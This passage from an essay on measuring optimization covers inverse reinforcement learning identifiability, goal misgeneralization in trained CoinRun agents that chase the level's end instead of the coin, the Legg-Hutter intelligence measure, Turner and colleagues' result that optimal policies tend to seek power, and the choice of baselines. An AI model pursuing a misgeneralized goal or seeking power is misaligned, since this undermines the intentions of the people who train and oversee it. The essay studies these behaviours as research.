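Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show why one environment isn't enough and two may be. They consider agents that randomize their actions to a known degree, choosing better actions more often. Any reward function f that fits such an agent's policy π has the form

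$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where λ measures how much the agent randomizes and T gives the probability of each next state. v(s) is the value the agent places on being in state s, including everything it expects to gain from there on. We can choose the values v(s) freely and still get the same policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy gives us only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state.

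The two targets are hard to tell apart because the policy depends on both what the agent gets now and what it expects later. For example, someone might take a dull job because she likes the work or because of where it could lead. If she would still take it while caring much less about the future, it is more likely that she likes the work.

A second environment or discount factor gives us another expression for the same rewards. Setting the two expressions equal gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns, since each case has its own v. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two cases differ enough, only one reward function fits both, up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of whether they differ enough, which is that 19 of the 40 equations must be linearly independent.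 If the environments are very similar, though, small errors in measuring the agent's behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

We also need to know how the agent discounts the future. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), two reward functions can produce identical behaviour under one form of discounting but have different best policies under standard exponential discounting, unless both forms give the same weight to a reward one step ahead.

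All these results assume that the agent has a fixed reward function and pursues it in a way we already understand. They narrow down a competent system's target, but they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose rival explanations change the planner along with the reward.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration with trained AI agents. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore fit the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally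 ignored it and ran to the end.

Counting how often the agent gets the coin would be a misleading test of whether the coin is its target, because the agent can run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also kept moving to the right after it passed the coin.

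"Go to the right" and "go to the wall" still fit the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is strong evidence that the wall wasn't its target. But the agent always starts at the left, so this doesn't distinguish "go right" from "get away from the starting point". Testing that would require starting the agent elsewhere.

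However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates how well the agent is doing, assigned the highest value to being at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. If we looked only at the critic, we might conclude that the agent's target was the wall. Looking inside a system can therefore suggest rival targets, but we still need to check which one its behaviour follows.

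In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving out cases where the red line was in the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. The training rewards had not favoured colour over shape. But the choice of test maze didn't change the trained network, so the network already tended to follow colour before the test.

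Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau, McGill and Legg's comparison of agents and devices to simulated paths through a grid. When a path led to the place where the goal used to be, describing it took about 20 bits on the agent hypothesis and 43 on the device hypothesis. The method therefore classified the path as goal-directed, even though it led to the wrong place. A path that was random until it reached a memorized route took 104 bits on the agent hypothesis and about 100 on the device hypothesis, so the method classified it as a device's.

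More varied training can make the intended target easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues put the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to find it anywhere.

### Which changes count as perturbations?

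Some targets predict the same behaviour under every perturbation we could make. Rolland and colleagues prove that if changes in part of the environment depend only on that part's past, no number of agents or environments is enough to identify the reward. A farmer may enjoy sunshine for its own sake, but if she can't affect the weather, this enjoyment need not change anything she does. The result matters more for knowing what would please her than for knowing what she optimizes, since she has no influence over the sunshine.

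We can also invent targets that differ only in situations that never arise. Artiga notes that we could replace Fodor's "mosquito or pellet" with "mosquito or flying pig". No experiment on dragonflies will distinguish that target from "mosquito". He follows Kim Sterelny in treating this as a general problem about which properties are natural, not one specific to theories of content. In practice, we would usually choose the simpler target.

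The size of a perturbation also matters. Suppose our heater can produce at most 3,000 watts, and the outdoor temperature falls to −25 degrees. The room cools to 5 degrees. It would have cooled to −10 if the heater had stayed at 1,500 watts, so the thermostat prevents half of the 30-degree fall. Powers's test is whether the change is much smaller than predicted, and someone has to decide whether half is small enough. An observer who tested the thermostat only in mild weather would never have to make that decision.

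Flint's satellite is a harder case because we have to decide which forces belong to the system and which are perturbations. Flint does not count satellites as optimizing systems, but the reader who pointed out the effect of atmospheric drag added that many have thrusters to correct their orbits. If we include the thrusters in the system and treat drag as a perturbation, the satellite is an optimizing system whose target is its assigned orbit. If we include drag and treat the thrusters as a perturbation, she argued, its target is a pile of wreckage on the ground.

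I don't think these descriptions are equally good. We choose which target to test, but the forces on the satellite determine whether it passes. While the thrusters have fuel, the satellite stays up despite the drag, so it passes Flint's test for the orbit. It fails the test for the wreckage because the thrusters keep it from falling. Once the fuel runs out, the results reverse.

The same reader made a similar suggestion about billiard balls. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would usually keep bouncing until they fell into the pockets. We could therefore call the table an optimizing system for getting balls into pockets, and treat friction as a perturbation. But every real table has friction, which often stops the balls before they reach a pocket. The table passes the test only if we leave friction off the list of perturbations it has to withstand, and Flint's definition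 has no rule for whether we may do so.

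## Whose preferences should optimization be measured by?

Once we find a system's target, we still have to decide whether to score the system by it. Suppose experiments show that a swarm of locusts tends to eat as much of a field as it can. We could rank the possible states of the field by how much the locusts have eaten or by how much barley is left for the farmer. We could also use many rankings and average the scores.

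### The system's own ordering

Yudkowsky uses the optimizer's own ordering because he wants to predict what it will do. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says that if he thinks something is a powerful intelligence and knows something about its preferences, he expects it to bring about outcomes that rank high by those preferences.

Measuring optimization by an agent's own preferences requires knowing its goal. One commenter in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* pointed out that nobody has a rigorous way to find this out. Another suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score, but immediately noticed that every system's goal would then turn out to be making sure the laws of physics hold, and every system would achieve it perfectly.

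A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how such a goal could earn a high score. Suppose we list one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and 1,023 in which they break in different ways, and rank the first above all the others. If the baseline makes all 1,024 equally likely, a system with this ranking scores 10 bits for doing nothing, since the laws of physics hold whatever it does. The commenter proposed a baseline that reflects what would have happened anyway, which reduces the score to 0. But scoring a system by whichever goal gives the highest score still doesn't work, because "exactly this outcome" is one of the possible goals and no other goal can beat it.

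We could instead infer the goal from the system's behaviour, but scoring the same behaviour against that goal is circular. Another commenter imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. If we rank the holes by how often the ball ends up in them, and use a baseline that makes all three equally likely, the ball scores 1.58 bits for the large hole, 0.58 for the medium one and 0 for the small one, which averages 1.17 bits. No other ranking would give this ball a higher average, because this one gives the highest scores to the holes it enters most often. With a ranking chosen this way, any ball that enters the three holes at different rates would average more than 0.72 bits, which is the average for a ball that enters them equally often.

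We can guard against luck by inferring the ranking from some of the rolls and testing it on the rest. The ball would still pass this test, because it will keep tending to roll into the large hole. We would learn more by moving the hole and checking whether the ball still ends up in it.

Even if we know the goal, a system can get a high score because its preferences are easy to satisfy. One commenter was reluctant to say that someone who is happiest watching television at home all the time has a lot of optimization power. If only one in a thousand baseline evenings is as good by his standards, he scores about 10 bits every night. A surgeon who hopes to save every patient scores less than 7 bits if one in a hundred baseline outcomes is as good as the surgeon's results. The television watcher's score would fall if the baseline were what happens to a man who makes no effort, since such a man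 may well watch television too.

It is therefore hard to compare systems that have different goals. A commenter described two agents that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. The first scores higher. In Stuart Armstrong's example, a system whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet has more optimization power than an otherwise identical system whose goal is to write one while in the Andromeda galaxy, even though the second system may well be more dangerous.

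Armstrong also notes that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, because the king can get more of what he wants. Armstrong doesn't consider this a drawback, since he wants to measure how much power a system has in its real position, and the king's power comes partly from his position. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point about a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot then has far more optimization power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

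Yudkowsky's answer, as summarized in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, is that measuring intelligence requires dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the earlier optimization that went into the system. This would count the king's army and treasury against him. But a commenter on *Economic definition of intelligence* objected that something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else of value, which depends on one's ultimate goal. A king who wants nothing but a palace gives up nothing by spending all his gold on it. So we need to know his preferences to work out both what he has spent and what he has achieved.

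### The farmer's ordering

We can avoid asking what a system wants by ranking outcomes according to what we want. Suppose the farmer has seven strips of barley and could lose anywhere from none to all seven by harvest. In years without locusts, weather and disease make these eight outcomes equally likely, and we use that distribution as the baseline.

| Strips lost | Score on the locusts' ordering | Score on the farmer's ordering |
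|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 6 | 2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 4 | 1 bit | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 3 bits |

If the locusts come and the farmer loses all seven strips, that outcome scores 3 bits on the locusts' preference ordering and 0 bits on his. The 3 bits are some evidence that something besides bad weather contributed to the loss, and if the same thing happens several years in a row, the farmer can predict what the locusts will do next time. The score of 0 means that he could not have done worse, which matters more if he is deciding whether to keep locusts out.

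But the farmer's score doesn't measure how bad a result is, because the worst of eight outcomes and the worst of a million both score 0. To measure harm, we can reverse his ordering so that worse harvests rank higher. The locusts then score 3 bits of harm. A hailstorm that ruined the whole field would score the same, even though hail doesn't seek out barley.

This is also why a high score on our ordering doesn't show that a system shares our goal, as with Filan's liver and his bank balance. But we often want to know how useful something is, whether or not it has a goal, as when Yudkowsky ranks cars by how well they serve their users. An observer's ordering also lets us compare systems with different goals. The farmer can compare locusts with geese by how much barley each leaves him.

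Measuring optimization by humanity's preferences is harder than measuring it by one farmer's. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws on moral philosophy and the psychology of motivation to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. It recommends looking to theories in which what is good for people depends on what they would want under ideal conditions. To use such a theory, we would have to work out what people would want in conditions that nobody has observed.

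### What impresses people

A result can be very good by human standards without impressing anyone. Yudkowsky argues that impressiveness is more complicated than optimization power and should be defined in terms of it, rather than the other way round. A solution that would be very hard for a chimpanzee to find may seem obvious to us, and we give it little credit because we compare it with what a person could easily do, not with what a random process would produce.

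One reader tested this with two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must be equal, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and either scores 9,999,999 bits under a random baseline. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when treated as a music file. Composing a song seems far harder than repeating a digit, yet its score is about 20 bits lower if a million times as many strings qualify.

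Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately think of a short program that solves it. Someone who could only try strings at random and learn whether each one succeeded would find it harder than the song. He also noted that people give credit only once for writing a program, however many problems it solves. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could count it as a single achievement, although the computer has to search for good moves again in every game.

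Impressiveness therefore differs from optimization power mainly in its baseline. We can agree on which strings are solutions and still disagree about how impressive it is to find one.

### Averaging over goals

When no single ordering seems right, averaging one outcome's score over every possible ordering doesn't help, because every outcome gets the same average. Leaving out ties, each state of the barley field ranks first in an eighth of the orderings, second in another eighth, and so on. Every state therefore averages about 1.09 bits, and a bare field scores as well as a full one. To get a useful average, we have to consider what would happen if the system had different goals.

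In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) average over goals to measure an agent's intelligence, which they define informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Each environment gives the agent a numerical reward, which the agent has to learn how to earn. They chose this over building a goal into each agent, because each agent would then have only one. One environment might reward winning at chess, and another might reward guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Because the environment determines the goal, averaging over environments also averages over goals.

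There are infinitely many computable environments, so Legg and Hutter can't give them all equal weight. They give simpler ones more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for environment μ, and V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

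Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and the third was chess. Deep Blue scores 1 at chess and 0 elsewhere, so its total is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learning program that scores 0.5 in each of the other two and 0 at chess gets about 0.19. Under their full measure, Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

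Different weights would change the result. If all three environments counted equally, Deep Blue and the learning program would tie, and if chess counted for more than a third of the total, Deep Blue would win. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that we could restrict the set of environments, or replace the weights with the "Speed Prior", which favours environments that are quick to compute. Hibbard showed that even if we keep Legg and Hutter's rule, the weights depend on the programming language. The measure also can't be computed exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says it isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. It remains influential as a definition, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it as a candidate.

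Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also average over goals, but they measure the position an agent is in rather than the agent. They define the power of a state s as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

where D is a probability distribution over reward functions R, and γ is the discount factor. V* is the most reward that an agent starting from s could expect, with later rewards discounted. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

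Suppose each room in a building has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent locked in one room can expect 1/2. If it can settle in either of two rooms, it will choose the better one and can expect 2/3, and with three rooms it can expect 3/4. More options therefore mean more power, but only for some distributions over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for being in the locked room and 0 for being anywhere else, the agent has the most power in the locked room.

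Turner and colleagues respond by considering every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. Suppose one door leads to room A and another leads to a hall from which the agent can settle in B or C. If exactly one of the three rooms has a reward, the second door is better in two cases out of three. They prove that, given certain symmetries in the environment, a state with more options is better under at least as many rearrangements as it is worse. But this count gives every rearrangement equal weight, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, for example because people who design AI systems usually try to choose a good reward function.

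This definition rates the idiot king's position as very powerful regardless of who holds it, because it assumes the holder would use it perfectly. Turner and colleagues recognize a similar difficulty with lottery tickets. You could choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

They therefore offer a second version, which uses the best plan the agent knows for each goal instead of the best possible plan. In an example with five places to end up, and random rewards like those in the building, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach three of the places can expect 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five can expect 5/6. Under this version, a brilliant peasant could have more power than a king who doesn't know what his ministers can do for him.

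### When the answers compete

For most purposes, we don't have to choose between these measures. The farmer can use the locusts' preference ordering to predict what they will do, and his own to judge whether he should want them to do it. Averaging over goals would help him work out whether he could train them to eat weeds instead.

The measures do compete if someone asks simply how much the locusts optimize. Suppose the barley is diseased and the farmer now wants to clear the field. His ordering reverses, and the locusts' score on it rises from 0 bits to 3, although they behave exactly as before. Their score on their own ordering stays the same. That is a good reason to use their ordering for this question, even though it is hard to find out. The examples of the idiot king and the television watcher don't weaken this reason, since they show only that a system can get what it wants without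 being clever or versatile.

We can test whether a system's "own" ordering is just another observer's choice. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether, for every mind that sees a person flick a switch to save the world, another might see someone trying to emit a photon of waste heat who hit the switch by accident. To tell these apart, we can show the person that the switch is already in the safe position. Someone who wants to save the world will leave it alone, while someone who wants to emit photons has as much reason to flick it as before.

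## What should the achieved outcome be compared with?

After choosing a preference ordering, we still need a baseline, and the simplest one gives every outcome the same probability. Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the best of 10<sup>10</sup> possible outputs, and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66.4 bits, although printing 0 is just as easy.

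Some comparisons between agents stay the same when the set of possible outcomes grows. Suppose a second agent prints 1,000,000. It scores 13.3 bits on the ten-digit printer and 46.5 on the twenty-digit one, 19.9 bits less than the first agent each time. Adding outcomes that are worse than both results raises both scores by the same amount, so we can still say how much better one agent did than the other. But adding better outcomes can change the difference between their scores. If the printer could also print the negative numbers down to −1,023, the agent that printed 0 would lose 10 bits and the second agent would lose almost nothing.

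Equal counting fails if the printer has no limit on digits. No probability distribution gives every whole number the same chance, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. If we let the number of digits grow, every output's score approaches infinity. If the agent prefers larger numbers instead, every output's score approaches 0, including a million's.

### Cubes of unknown size

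Equal counting relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that alternatives should get the same probability if we know of no reason to favour one over another. The principle works well enough for a prize behind one of three doors, but for quantities that vary continuously, we first have to decide which quantity to apply it to.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Interpretations of Probability*, the sides are between 0 and 1 foot long, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over side length gives 1/2. But such a cube has a face of at most a quarter of a square foot, so spreading probability evenly over face area gives 1/4, and spreading it over volume gives 1/8.

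Suppose someone wants large cubes and gets one whose side is 0.9 feet. Side length, face area and volume all give the same preference ordering over cubes, but the score depends on which one we use.

| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Probability of a side of at least 0.9 | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Side length to the power 0.01 | 0.00105 | 9.89 bits |
| Side length | 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
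| Face area | 0.19 | 2.40 bits |
| Volume | 0.271 | 1.88 bits |
| Side length to the power 20 | 0.878 | 0.19 bits |

If the side length raised to the power k is uniform, the score is

$$\mathrm{OP}_k = -\log_2\left(1 - 0.9^k\right)$$

This falls smoothly from infinity to zero as k increases, so it passes through every positive number on the way. To get a score of b bits, we set

$$k = \frac{\ln(1 - 2^{-b})}{\ln 0.9}$$

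For example, a k of about 0.0093 gives exactly 10 bits. The same method works for any continuous quantity, as long as some of its range is better than the outcome and some is worse.

Restricting ourselves to ordinary quantities would rule out describing a cube by the hundredth root of its side, but would still leave length, area and volume. Someone painting the cubes has reason to use area, while someone casting them in concrete has reason to use volume. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz describes the difficulty as explaining which similarities between alternatives justify assigning them equal probability.

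### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in the 1880s. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

Suppose we draw the chord from one corner of the triangle and choose its direction evenly from the 180 degrees available. The chord is longer than the triangle's side when it falls within the triangle's 60-degree angle, so the probability is 1/3. Any chord is longer than the side when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Choosing the midpoint's distance from the centre evenly therefore gives 1/2. Choosing the midpoint evenly over the area of the circle gives 1/4, because a circle of half the radius has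 a quarter of the area. If somebody wanted a long chord and got one barely longer than the triangle's side, their score would be 1.58 bits, 1 bit or 2 bits, depending on the method.

The physicist Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that the puzzle has a unique answer. He observed that Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size, its position or which way the observer was facing, so if the problem has a definite solution, it can't depend on any of these. He imagined tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor and looked for a distribution of chords that would be the same for a slightly smaller circle or one slightly to the side.

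His requirement about size leaves a whole family of distributions for the midpoint. In a circle of radius R, the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre must be

$$P(\text{distance} \leq r) = \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^q$$

for some positive number q. A longer chord has a midpoint within R/2, which has a probability of 2<sup>−q</sup>, so a chord that just beats the triangle's side scores exactly q bits. At this stage, any positive score is still possible. The requirement about position then sets q to 1, because only then do the straws produce the same distribution on a circle that has been moved sideways. The probability is 1/2.

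Jaynes and a colleague tested this by standing over a five-inch circle and tossing broom straws at it. The chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes admitted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. But someone who can't reliably hit the circle surely can't make straws fall one way on it and another way on a neighbouring circle. The symmetrical distribution takes the least skill to produce, which is close to what we want from a baseline that represents the absence of optimization.

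However, Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries give different answers for different ways of producing chords. Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, and rotate a straw around each dart until the dart is at the midpoint of a chord. If we move the circle, a tossed straw's chord stays on the same line but has a new midpoint, whereas a dart's chord keeps its midpoint but lies on a new line. Requiring the result to be independent of the circle's position therefore gives a different equation, from which q is 2 and the probability is 1/4.

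We can also get a probability of 1/3 by standing at the centre of the circle, spinning a needle, walking in the direction it points until we reach the circumference, and spinning it again to choose the direction of the chord. This procedure works in the same way for a circle of any size in any position, so requiring those symmetries adds no constraint. The direction we face before each spin shouldn't matter either, and that is enough to make the probability 1/3. On Drory's view, Jaynes's argument was already a mathematical description of tossing straws, so his straw-tossing experiment didn't confirm an abstract argument.

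Philosophers disagree about what this implies for the principle of indifference. Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, says that Bertrand's question is vague and that each clear version of it has its own consistent answer. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, replies that not knowing how the chord was chosen is just more ignorance, which the principle is supposed to handle. If we apply the principle to the methods themselves, averaging 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 gives a probability of 0.361 and a score of 1.47 bits. But Drory also describes a fourth method, letting a balanced stick fall from the edge of the circle, which gives 1/3 again. Counting it separately changes the score to 1.50 bits, so Bertrand's paradox recurs when we decide how to count the methods.

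Shackel has the stronger argument if the principle is meant to produce probabilities from ignorance alone, but a measure of optimization doesn't have to do that. To find out how well someone aims, we can compare their straws with straws tossed carelessly and their darts with darts thrown carelessly, without needing a single answer that covers both.

Symmetry helps even less with the cubes. We might require the distribution to be the same at every scale, so that a side is as likely to be between 1 and 2 inches as between 2 and 4. No probability distribution does this all the way down to zero, so we also have to assume a minimum size for the factory's cubes. The 0.9-foot cube then scores 4.45 bits if the minimum is a tenth of the maximum, and 5.45 bits if it is a hundredth.

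Jaynes conceded that he couldn't solve a similar problem about mixing wine and water. If a mixture is at least half wine, the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 when the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 when the ratio of water to wine is. He suggested that the problem might leave so many things unspecified that no solution could be independent of them all.

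### Maximum entropy

The principle of *maximum entropy* tells us to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. For a list of separate outcomes with probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If we know only the list of states, entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so we are back to counting states. The principle is more useful when we know something else. Suppose the eight states from earlier are ranked from 0 to 7, and the average rank without optimization is 2. The distribution with the highest entropy then makes each state about 27% less likely than the one ranked just below it. State 7 has a probability of about 1 in 31, so reaching it scores 4.95 bits instead of 3. Someone still has to supply the average, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory of which constraints to impose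 when there are infinitely many outcomes.

For continuous quantities, the principle also needs a *background measure*, which tells us how much room each part of the range takes up. To see why, we can divide the cubes into bins by side length and apply the formula. Narrower bins give a higher entropy, without limit, so we subtract a term that depends only on the width of the bins. What remains is

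$$h = -\int f(x) \log_2 f(x)\, dx$$

where f is the probability density. But h depends on which quantity we call x. If side length is uniform between 0 and 1 foot, h is 0 when we calculate it from side lengths and −1.30 bits when we calculate it from volumes, even though the cubes are the same. Maximizing h over side lengths tells us to make side length uniform, and maximizing it over volumes tells us to make volume uniform.

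The usual remedy is to replace h with

$$h_m = -\int f(x) \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{m(x)}\, dx$$

where m is the background measure. When we change from lengths to volumes, f and m change together and their ratio stays the same, so h<sub>m</sub> no longer depends on the description. If we have no other constraints and m is itself a probability distribution, the f that maximizes this quantity is m. Maximum entropy can adjust a baseline to fit extra information, but it can't supply the one we start with.

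### What physics singles out

We can sometimes learn from physics which cases to treat as equal. James Clerk Maxwell predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density by treating certain molecular arrangements as equally likely. The prediction seemed contrary to common sense, but experiments then confirmed it, as Jaynes emphasizes.

Experiments can also overturn a count that looks obvious. Suppose two particles can each be in state 1 or state 2, and the target is to have both in state 1. If we count the particles separately, there are four arrangements and the target scores 2 bits. But exchanging two photons doesn't produce a new arrangement, so photons have only three arrangements and the target scores 1.58 bits. Electrons can't share a state, so for them the target is impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, we couldn't have learned which particles follow which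 rule by reasoning about ignorance.

For larger mechanical systems, the standard choice is *phase-space volume*. A point in phase space gives the position and momentum of every particle. If every point in a region moves under the laws of mechanics, the region may stretch and twist, but its volume stays the same, by Liouville's theorem. If we measured the region using the cube of each momentum, its size would generally change. So physics gives us a reason to prefer one set of variables, which we didn't have in the cube factory example.

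This doesn't fully settle the choice of measure, because weighting each point by some function of its energy also gives a measure that stays the same as the system evolves. We also have to put the system in a container and limit its energy, because phase space has infinite volume. But physicists have good reasons for these choices too. Some systems reach a standard distribution on their own. A comment on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* gives the example of a particle jostled by heat, which settles into the distribution with the highest entropy its constraints allow.

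But ordinary heating and cooling then count as vast amounts of optimization. Thermodynamic entropy measures the phase-space volume available to a substance, and the entropy of one gram of water falls by about 1.2 joules per kelvin when it freezes. A gram of ice therefore takes up about one part in 2 to the power 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> of the volume available to the liquid. If a puddle freezes overnight, and we rank ice above water and use the puddle's phase-space volume as the baseline, each gram scores about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits. By comparison, putting a hundred books in alphabetical order scores 525 bits if all orders are equally likely.

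One reply is that we drew the boundary too tightly and should have included the air. The water gives off heat as it freezes, and if the air is at −5 degrees, the air's entropy rises by about 2% more than the water's falls. When we count the puddle and the air together, states with a frozen puddle take up almost all the available volume of states, so the freezing scores almost nothing.

However, a wider boundary doesn't help with a hot spring. The spring is far from equilibrium with its surroundings, and hot water below cold air is an extremely improbable arrangement in the phase space of the whole valley. If we rank hot water above cold, the spring gets a very high score, as a boiling kettle does in a kitchen. Phase-space volume is the amount of the space of possible states that an outcome occupies. To distinguish a kettle from a hot spring, we need to know what would have happened otherwise,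 starting from the cold tap water or hot rocks that were actually there.

One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoped to avoid using probabilities by counting a system as objectively optimized when the Kolmogorov complexity of its state falls. The participant's example was that an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water. On that proposal, a puddle that freezes counts as optimized, though its frozen state need not be better for anyone.

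### The world without the optimizer

A more promising baseline is what would have happened without the optimizer. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, so the robot scores 11 bits.

This baseline avoids the problem with the cubes. Suppose an inspector chooses large cubes from a factory machine's output, and 5% of the cubes have sides of at least 0.9 feet. Taking one cube at random from the machine is a reasonable baseline for the inspector, and a 0.9-foot cube scores 4.32 bits. The score is the same whether we record lengths, areas or volumes, because the same 5% of cubes are at least that large. The printer's score also stops depending on how many digits it can print. If the printer produces a 0 when nobody sends it a number, the agent scores 0 bits.

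It is harder to say what counts as the same outcome in a world without the system. Armstrong gives the example of a system that makes state 6 happen out of eight possible states, numbered 0 to 7. The baseline assumes that all eight would have been equally likely without the system. But a full description of a state includes whether the system exists, so the baseline states are not the ones the system was choosing between. We also can't just add the system to state 0, because it would never have let state 0 happen. Armstrong concludes that we need some coarse-graining that matches worlds with the system to worlds without it.

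For the robot, we can rank only the condition of the furniture and floor, and ignore whether a robot is standing in the corner. This doesn't work for systems whose targets concern their own state. If a cat's target is to stay alive, it has a probability of 0 in a world without the cat, so every living cat gets an infinite score. A better baseline might be a cat that doesn't look for food, but then we are no longer comparing the outcome with a world without the optimizer.

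*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) raises a different objection, using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to an airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. We might measure the friend's optimization power by comparing this result with turning at random. If there are ten intersections, each with three ways to go, and only one route reaches the airport in time, the friend scores 15.8 bits.

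Yudkowsky doesn't expect the friend to turn at random, though. He believes they will arrive on time, whichever route the friend takes. To get the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is competently pursuing a goal and keep his other beliefs. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", because we can't selectively forget an agent without first identifying it. He therefore thinks we can use the measure to check agents we have already located, but not to find them.

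Even after we draw a boundary around the optimizer, we have to decide how much of it to leave out of the baseline. If we leave out only the friend's knowledge of the city, the car turns at random but stops at red lights. If we leave out the friend's ability to drive, the car soon crashes. If we leave out the friend altogether, the car stays parked. The last two baselines give the friend credit for steering and braking as well as for choosing the route, and none of the three seems to be the correct one.

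The objection doesn't matter when we already know what to remove, as with the robot. It is more serious for Flint's tree, which has no separate part that does the optimizing. Removing each part in turn wouldn't locate the optimizers either. Filan's liver would score well as an optimizer of his bank balance, because removing it would lower the balance.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". The example is getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The score should reflect this, and it will if the baseline makes tacos rarer in the desert. But to set that probability correctly, we have to know how tacos come to be in various places and what stands in the way of getting one, which is most of what we hoped to learn from the measure about the task's difficulty.

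This seems right about where the difficulty lies, but that doesn't make the formula useless, because we can often measure how frequently something happens without understanding why. For example, someone who has counted the cubes can score the inspector without knowing how the machine works.

### Default actions

We can avoid removing a system by asking what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, we can leave the cat where it is and imagine it doing nothing. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likes that a baseline of doing nothing gives more credit to someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 than to someone who already had $1,000,000 and left it alone, which seems right.

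What counts as "doing nothing" is clear enough for a person with money in the bank, but less clear for a thermostat. It could mean that the heater is switched off, or that it stays at the level it was using before the weather changed. If it is −5 degrees outdoors, the room in our earlier example ends up at −5 in the first case and 10 in the second. Doing nothing can also have a dramatic effect, as when a night guard has to press a button every hour to stop an alarm from sounding.

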